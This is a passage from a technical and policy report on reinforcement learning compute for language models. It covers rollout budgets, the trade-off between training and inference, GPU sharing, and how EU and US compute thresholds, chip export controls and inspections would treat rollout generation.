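| 90% | 92% | 94% | 97% |

Suppose the model started at 40% and its ceiling is 64.5%. Using 41% more compute would add about 3.5 percentage points if the model had made half of that gain, and one point if it had made 90%. Spare GPUs therefore help a company most if its training run would otherwise stop early.

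The ceiling depends on the method and the model. In an early version of their method, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by computing the model's last layer at higher precision, which reduced the mismatch between generator and trainer. This change mattered much less once they had made their other improvements. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so a better base model can help more than a large number of extra rollouts.

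Two other changes do need a lot of generation. Raising the limit on response length from 14,000 tokens to about 32,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, and so did using larger batches. A company could use spare GPUs for either, although the trainer would also have more text to process. Khatri and colleagues already used four generator GPUs for every trainer GPU in their standard setup.

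### More attempts at each problem

A company can also use extra rollouts to attempt each problem more times, which raises the chance of getting the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including a success, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. The larger group takes four times as many rollouts and yields about three times as many useful problems, so it helps mainly when hard problems are scarce.

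Cheng, Xie and colleagues, in *IsoCompute Playbook*, looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of rollouts:

total rollouts = problems per step × attempts per problem × training steps

Most of the tests used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The best number of attempts per problem grew with the total budget, then leveled off. More attempts made the model more reliable on easy problems it could already solve and helped it find rare solutions to hard ones. The number of problems per step mattered little unless it was very small or very large.

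The best number of attempts leveled off sooner when the set of problems was small, because the model began to overfit. It also leveled off sooner on harder problems, where the model needed many updates in sequence to make progress. This limits the value of a brief burst of spare GPUs, which can allow more attempts per update but can't replace the later updates.

Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem when they kept the number of rollouts per step fixed. The two results may be compatible, since Khatri and colleagues tested a narrower range and said that differences might appear with much larger batches. The trainer's limit still applies in both cases. Cheng, Xie and colleagues assume that the trainer processes everything the generator produces, so quadrupling the attempts also quadruples the training work unless the system filters some of them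 out.

A higher score doesn't always mean a model can solve new kinds of problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math for 200 steps, using about 1.6 million rollouts. Its single-attempt math score rose, but with 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model often solved more problems than the trained one. Reinforcement learning had made the model better at choosing among solutions and made its solutions less varied.

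The result was different on a planning task that the original model rarely solved, where training raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Training on math also raised scores in some other subjects and lowered them in others. A Gemma 3 model trained on the same problems often changed in the opposite direction, so a company can't assume that rollouts in one subject will improve the whole model.

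The researchers also compared the strategies the two models used on 240 questions. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new abilities, because a strategy the original model used in 4% of its answers would be missing from a set of 16 more than half the time.

### Longer training or longer thinking

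A company can use its GPUs to train a model further or to let the model think longer about each request. Ord compared the two using OpenAI's charts for o1. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the model's score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take a 10,000-fold increase.

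Ord found a similar slope for o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. It could match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. His rule of thumb amounts to:

equivalent increase in thinking = √(increase in reinforcement learning)

By this rule, the 41% gain from 79 extra GPUs would be equivalent to about 19% more thinking per request. On the part of the AIME curve that Ord used, where each tenfold increase in training adds about 15 points, the same gain would add roughly two points.

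Training can still be the better use of GPUs because it is done once, while longer thinking takes more compute on every request. Suppose DeepSeek wanted the benefit of three times as much thinking. If serving compute rose in proportion, the fleet would need another 87,000 GPU-hours every day. A tenfold increase in the reinforcement learning used for R1-Zero and R1 would take about 1.3 million extra GPU-hours, or 15 days of that additional serving.

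Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning takes more compute than the last. If reinforcement learning already used as much compute as V3's pretraining, another tenfold increase would take about 24 million GPU-hours, or nine months of the additional serving, and would raise total training compute 5.5-fold. Ord therefore expected a further 10- or 100-fold increase to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which gains would require much more compute.

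He also estimates that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next through reinforcement learning (RL) alone would take a million times as much RL. This is much less certain than the 10,000-fold figure, because he assumes that 100 times as much pretraining is equivalent to 1,000 times as much inference, and then squares the 1,000. If the inference multiple were 300 instead, the estimate would be 90,000.

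Comparing training with longer thinking also leaves out problems that the earlier model couldn't solve however long it thought. Ord himself says that reinforcement learning taught models to make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times as long in one pair of Anthropic models. The planning results above give this objection some support, since the trained model solved more problems even when both models had 1,024 attempts, but the math results count against it. Both tests used many separate attempts rather than one long one, so they don't show whether the earlier model could have solved the same problems by thinking longer.

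The slope may also improve. OpenAI's curves come from particular methods and tasks, and Khatri and colleagues showed that small changes in method can greatly affect the result. Companies increased compute quickly while reinforcement learning was cheap, and they may now gain more by investing in better tasks.

Results from newer models don't settle the question. Chen and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 74.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, two tests of coding agents. They say reinforcement learning was a major reason, but don't separate its effect from those of pretraining and longer thinking. They also cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Ord describes the same general pattern, in which each equal gain requires multiplying compute, but Amodei's remark doesn't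 specify how much performance rises with each multiplication.

If Ord is right that future gains will come mostly from longer thinking, serving fleets will have to grow. Their spare capacity at night would probably grow too, but each rollout would also be longer and use more of it.

### Idle time inside the training cluster

Before borrowing serving machines, a company can try to use the idle time of the GPUs it already has for training. *Minimize idle accelerators* (Lamba and Kamal, 2026) says that clusters for reinforcement learning stand idle 40% to 60% of the time because generation and training take turns. Asynchronous runs have less idle time, but still have some, especially when they allow little staleness. Lamba and Kamal work for Google and don't give the data behind their range, but Chen and colleagues' trainers waited 30% to 74% of the time.

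Their remedy, part of the open-source project llm-d, lets two runs take turns on the same GPUs. The waiting run's data stays in the server's main memory, as in WEAVE.

*RL Post-Training* (Lamba, Berce and colleagues) describes a test that ran the generators of two jobs on one server with eight H100s. The jobs trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The GPUs were busy 40% of the time with one job and 70% with two, so they did 1.75 times as much work. Two jobs that each need the GPUs 40% of the time should keep them busy 80% of the time, so each job probably took about 14% longer than it would have alone. Because two such jobs can fill at most 80% of the time, they could not reach the project's theoretical peak of 95%.

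The test used responses of at most 1,024 tokens, far shorter than those in current reasoning runs. A larger model would take longer to copy and need more main memory. Each job also has to release the GPUs itself, and can block the other if it doesn't.

A company with only one run could have the trainer's GPUs generate rollouts while they wait, as RLBoost does. If switching took no time and the trainer's GPUs generated as fast as the others, Chen and colleagues' Qwen run would be about 8% faster and the GLM-5 run about 67% faster. The Qwen run would gain much more from the 79 borrowed GPUs. In the GLM-5 run, the company could gain a lot from the hardware it already had, and even more by choosing harder problems.

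Sharing GPUs between training runs avoids the long-distance transfers and the risk of delaying users. It gets more total work out of the cluster but doesn't make any individual run faster, so it suits a company with many experiments waiting. Borrowed serving GPUs are more useful to a company that wants to finish one large run sooner and whose trainer is waiting for rollouts.

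## What follows for rules that separate training from inference?

Some laws on advanced AI apply only to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. If a serving fleet generates rollouts for a training run, the model's total depends on whether the law counts those operations as training.

### What counts toward a threshold

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer has to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The act's preamble lists "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" among the activities that count toward the threshold.

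The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that if synthetic data isn't public, "the forward passes used to generate the data, including discarded data, should be included". If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The annex that explains the counting doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but rollouts appear to count too, because they are text that a model generates for training and developers usually keep them private. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

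The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, uses nearly the same words. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in March 2026, and enforcement starts on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

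Neither state's definition mentions synthetic data or separates generating rollouts from training on them. The natural reading is that reinforcement learning includes its rollouts, because the method can't work without them. A developer just below the threshold could still argue that only the operations that update a model count as training. Using another model to generate text for pretraining is harder to fit into either definition.

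Two invented models show how much the answer can matter. Model A has 100 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. Its trainer then uses 1 trillion rollout tokens, and its generator discards 60% of its output, as in Chen and colleagues' first run. Model B's generator uses 4.5 times as much compute as its trainer, the average that Jaghouar and colleagues reported for INTELLECT-2.

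| Operations | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Training on rollouts | 0.6 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Generating rollouts | 0.5 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| **Total without generation** | 9.6 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| **Total with generation** | 10.1 × 10^24 | 10.5 × 10^25 |

Counting generation moves Model A just over the EU threshold and Model B just over the American one. Leaving it out lowers Model A's total by 5% and Model B's by 43%. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30% because compute is hard to measure, not to let developers leave out a category. A model whose pretraining compute alone exceeds the threshold is over it whether or not generation is counted.

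Developers may estimate operations from GPU use or from the size of the model and the amount of text. GPU use gives inaccurate estimates for rollouts because generators use so little of their arithmetic capacity. In Chen and colleagues' first run, a developer who assumed the same utilization for the generator as for the trainer would have overstated the generator's operations about fivefold. When a GPU alternates between serving users and generating rollouts, its hours are even harder to divide between the two. Logging the rollout tokens and multiplying by 2N is simpler.

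### Compute that is easy to leave out

The guidelines don't make clear whether the inference in Cursor's real-time method counts as training compute. Cursor trains on private text that its model wrote for users, so the rule on synthetic data seems to cover the operations that produced the text. But Cursor would have performed those operations anyway. The preamble also refers to work done "prior to deployment", which is hard to apply to a product that can get a new version every five hours. If a model with 100 billion active parameters processed 4 billion tokens in each five-hour cycle, a year of cycles would add about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, or 14% of the EU threshold.

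The European Commission also excludes some compute that clearly helps a model. A developer doesn't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, train a reward model, or train the teacher in distillation. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, for example, the developer would count the pretraining of the Qwen model that the student started from and the generation of the student's 800,000 samples, but not the roughly 2.8 million GPU-hours that went into R1 and its base model. An early version of New York's bill also covered models made by distillation, but the amended definition doesn't.

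Companies that modify another developer's model have a separate threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the trainer's work uses 20% of that compute, generating rollouts at Model A's rate adds another 17%, and the total of 37% exceeds the threshold. But for models below the systemic-risk level, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and a company could argue that generating rollouts doesn't contribute directly.

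California and New York both have ways to revise their definitions. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, notes that California's law requires an annual review. Starting in 2028, the New York office that enforces the RAISE Act will publish yearly reports that can recommend changes.

### Are chips for inference also chips for training?

Export controls limit hardware rather than models. Nvidia's H20 is well suited to decode, whether it is serving users or generating rollouts. Patel and AJ argued in June 2025 that the US ban on selling it to China would also slow Chinese reinforcement learning, because companies would generate fewer rollouts and take longer to produce and filter data.

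The main reply is that H20s are poor at computing gradients, so a company still needs stronger chips for its trainer. The specifications and rental prices in *WEAVE* allow a rough test. Take Chen and colleagues' first run, with 64 trainer GPUs and 192 generator GPUs, and assume that all of them were H800s. Matching the trainer's arithmetic and the generator's memory bandwidth with H20s would require:

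trainer: 64 × 990 / 148 ≈ 428 H20s

generator: 192 × 3.35 / 4 ≈ 161 H20s

| Hardware | Trainer, per hour | Generator, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800s only | $338 | $1,014 | $1,352 |
| H20s only | $792 | $298 | $1,090 |
| H800 trainer, H20 generator | $338 | $298 | $636 |

The trainer would cost 2.3 times as much on H20s as on H800s, but the whole run would cost less. This estimate is too favorable to the H20, because coding tasks involve a lot of prefill, which needs arithmetic, and spreading the trainer over 428 chips would add network traffic. Even so, a lack of stronger chips probably wouldn't prevent a reinforcement learning run of this size.

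The reply is much more convincing for pretraining. By the same measure, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, which took 2.66 million H800-hours, would take about 17.8 million H20-hours and cost $33 million instead of $14 million. Banning H20s therefore mainly restricts serving and rollouts, while banning H800s mainly restricts pretraining.

### The American rules at the end of 2026

In January 2026, after Patel and AJ wrote, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H20 has a TPP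 of about 2,400 and a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it falls well within both limits.

The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic and has more memory bandwidth, which makes the argument about the H20 less important. The Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026, the US had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties. Many of these chips may never have arrived. The Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, because Beijing also restricts imports. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China.

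Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. The bureau previously advised that export rules didn't cover services that provide computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed this. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes.

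That limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s, or about 8.1 million TPP, so a Chinese company could rent enough chips to repeat that run without reaching the limit. Pretraining V3 on 750 of these chips would take about five months. The threshold restricts how much computing power a company can use more than what it uses that power for.

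Unlike the January rule, the 12 million limit doesn't include memory bandwidth. About 5,000 H20s would reach the limit, and their combined bandwidth would be eight times that of 750 H100s. If the rule doesn't cover the H20, it places no limit on renting them. A threshold based only on arithmetic therefore leaves much more room for rollouts than for training.

The rule addresses runs spread over several sites by adding up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. Sites that generate rollouts for the same trainer seem to qualify. But if several cloud companies own the sites, each may see only its own part of the run.

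One exemption does depend on what the chips are used for. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, don't need a license, although companies must report using the exemption. Someone would have to check that the exempted chips aren't also generating rollouts at night.

Congress may tighten the rules further. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland reported in early December that leaders had agreed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defense act. The bills had not yet become law.

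### What could an inspector see?

These rules rely largely on what companies report about their models and customers. A stricter rule might allow a data center to serve users but forbid training there. To enforce it, an inspector would need to be able to distinguish serving from training. The traffic figures from published runs give some idea of what to look for, although they don't come from inspection trials.

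Full weight updates should be the easiest activity to detect, because they create gradient traffic and put extra data in GPU memory. An inspector would have to check the pattern of the traffic or the contents of GPU memory, not just the volume of traffic, because serving a large mixture-of-experts model also keeps a fast network busy. Training a small adapter would be much harder to spot, because it adds so little to either traffic or memory. An inspector who visited a fleet like DeepSeek's during the day might also find nothing unusual.

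Outgoing rollouts are a weak sign of training. Sending a batch of 512 long rollouts every ten minutes takes less than 2 megabits a second, which would be easy to miss in the traffic of a large service. Request logs would be more useful, because they would show GRPO's repeated prompts and its requests for the probability of every token. But logs contain users' private data, and on-policy distillation may need only one attempt per prompt, so it might not show this repetition.

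Incoming weight patches are more distinctive. A generator for a terabyte-sized model might receive a 20-gigabyte patch every ten minutes, or 144 a day, while an ordinary service changes its model far less often. A developer could hide this pattern by sending fewer patches and accepting rollouts from older weights. With one patch every 16 steps, the site would receive nine a day, not far from the four or five new versions that Cursor can release to its users.

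A site that generates synthetic data with a fixed teacher model receives no patches. Its work looks like any other batch job, and only the customer knows whether the text will be used to train a model. An inspection can therefore provide reasonable evidence that a site isn't computing full weight updates, but it can't rule out that the site is helping to train a model somewhere else.

### Regulating the trainer

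Patel and AJ expect the lines between inference and training to keep blurring, and they have good evidence for this in the case of generation. One argument for using the trainer as a point of control is that every useful rollout eventually has to reach it. For example, a regulator with access to INTELLECT-2's central cluster could have counted the rollouts it used without finding the contributors' machines, though the count would have missed any rollouts discarded before they reached the cluster.

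The trainer can be small enough to be hard to detect. Chen and colleagues used between 32 and 128 GPUs, which could be hidden among the thousands in a serving fleet. Methods such as DiLoCo might eventually let a developer divide the trainer between sites. A pretraining cluster is much easier to find, but a company that starts from a model with public weights doesn't need one. California's definition partly accounts for this by adding the original model's training compute to whatever the new developer uses. To apply it, the new developer needs a reliable figure for the original model's compute, including its rollouts.
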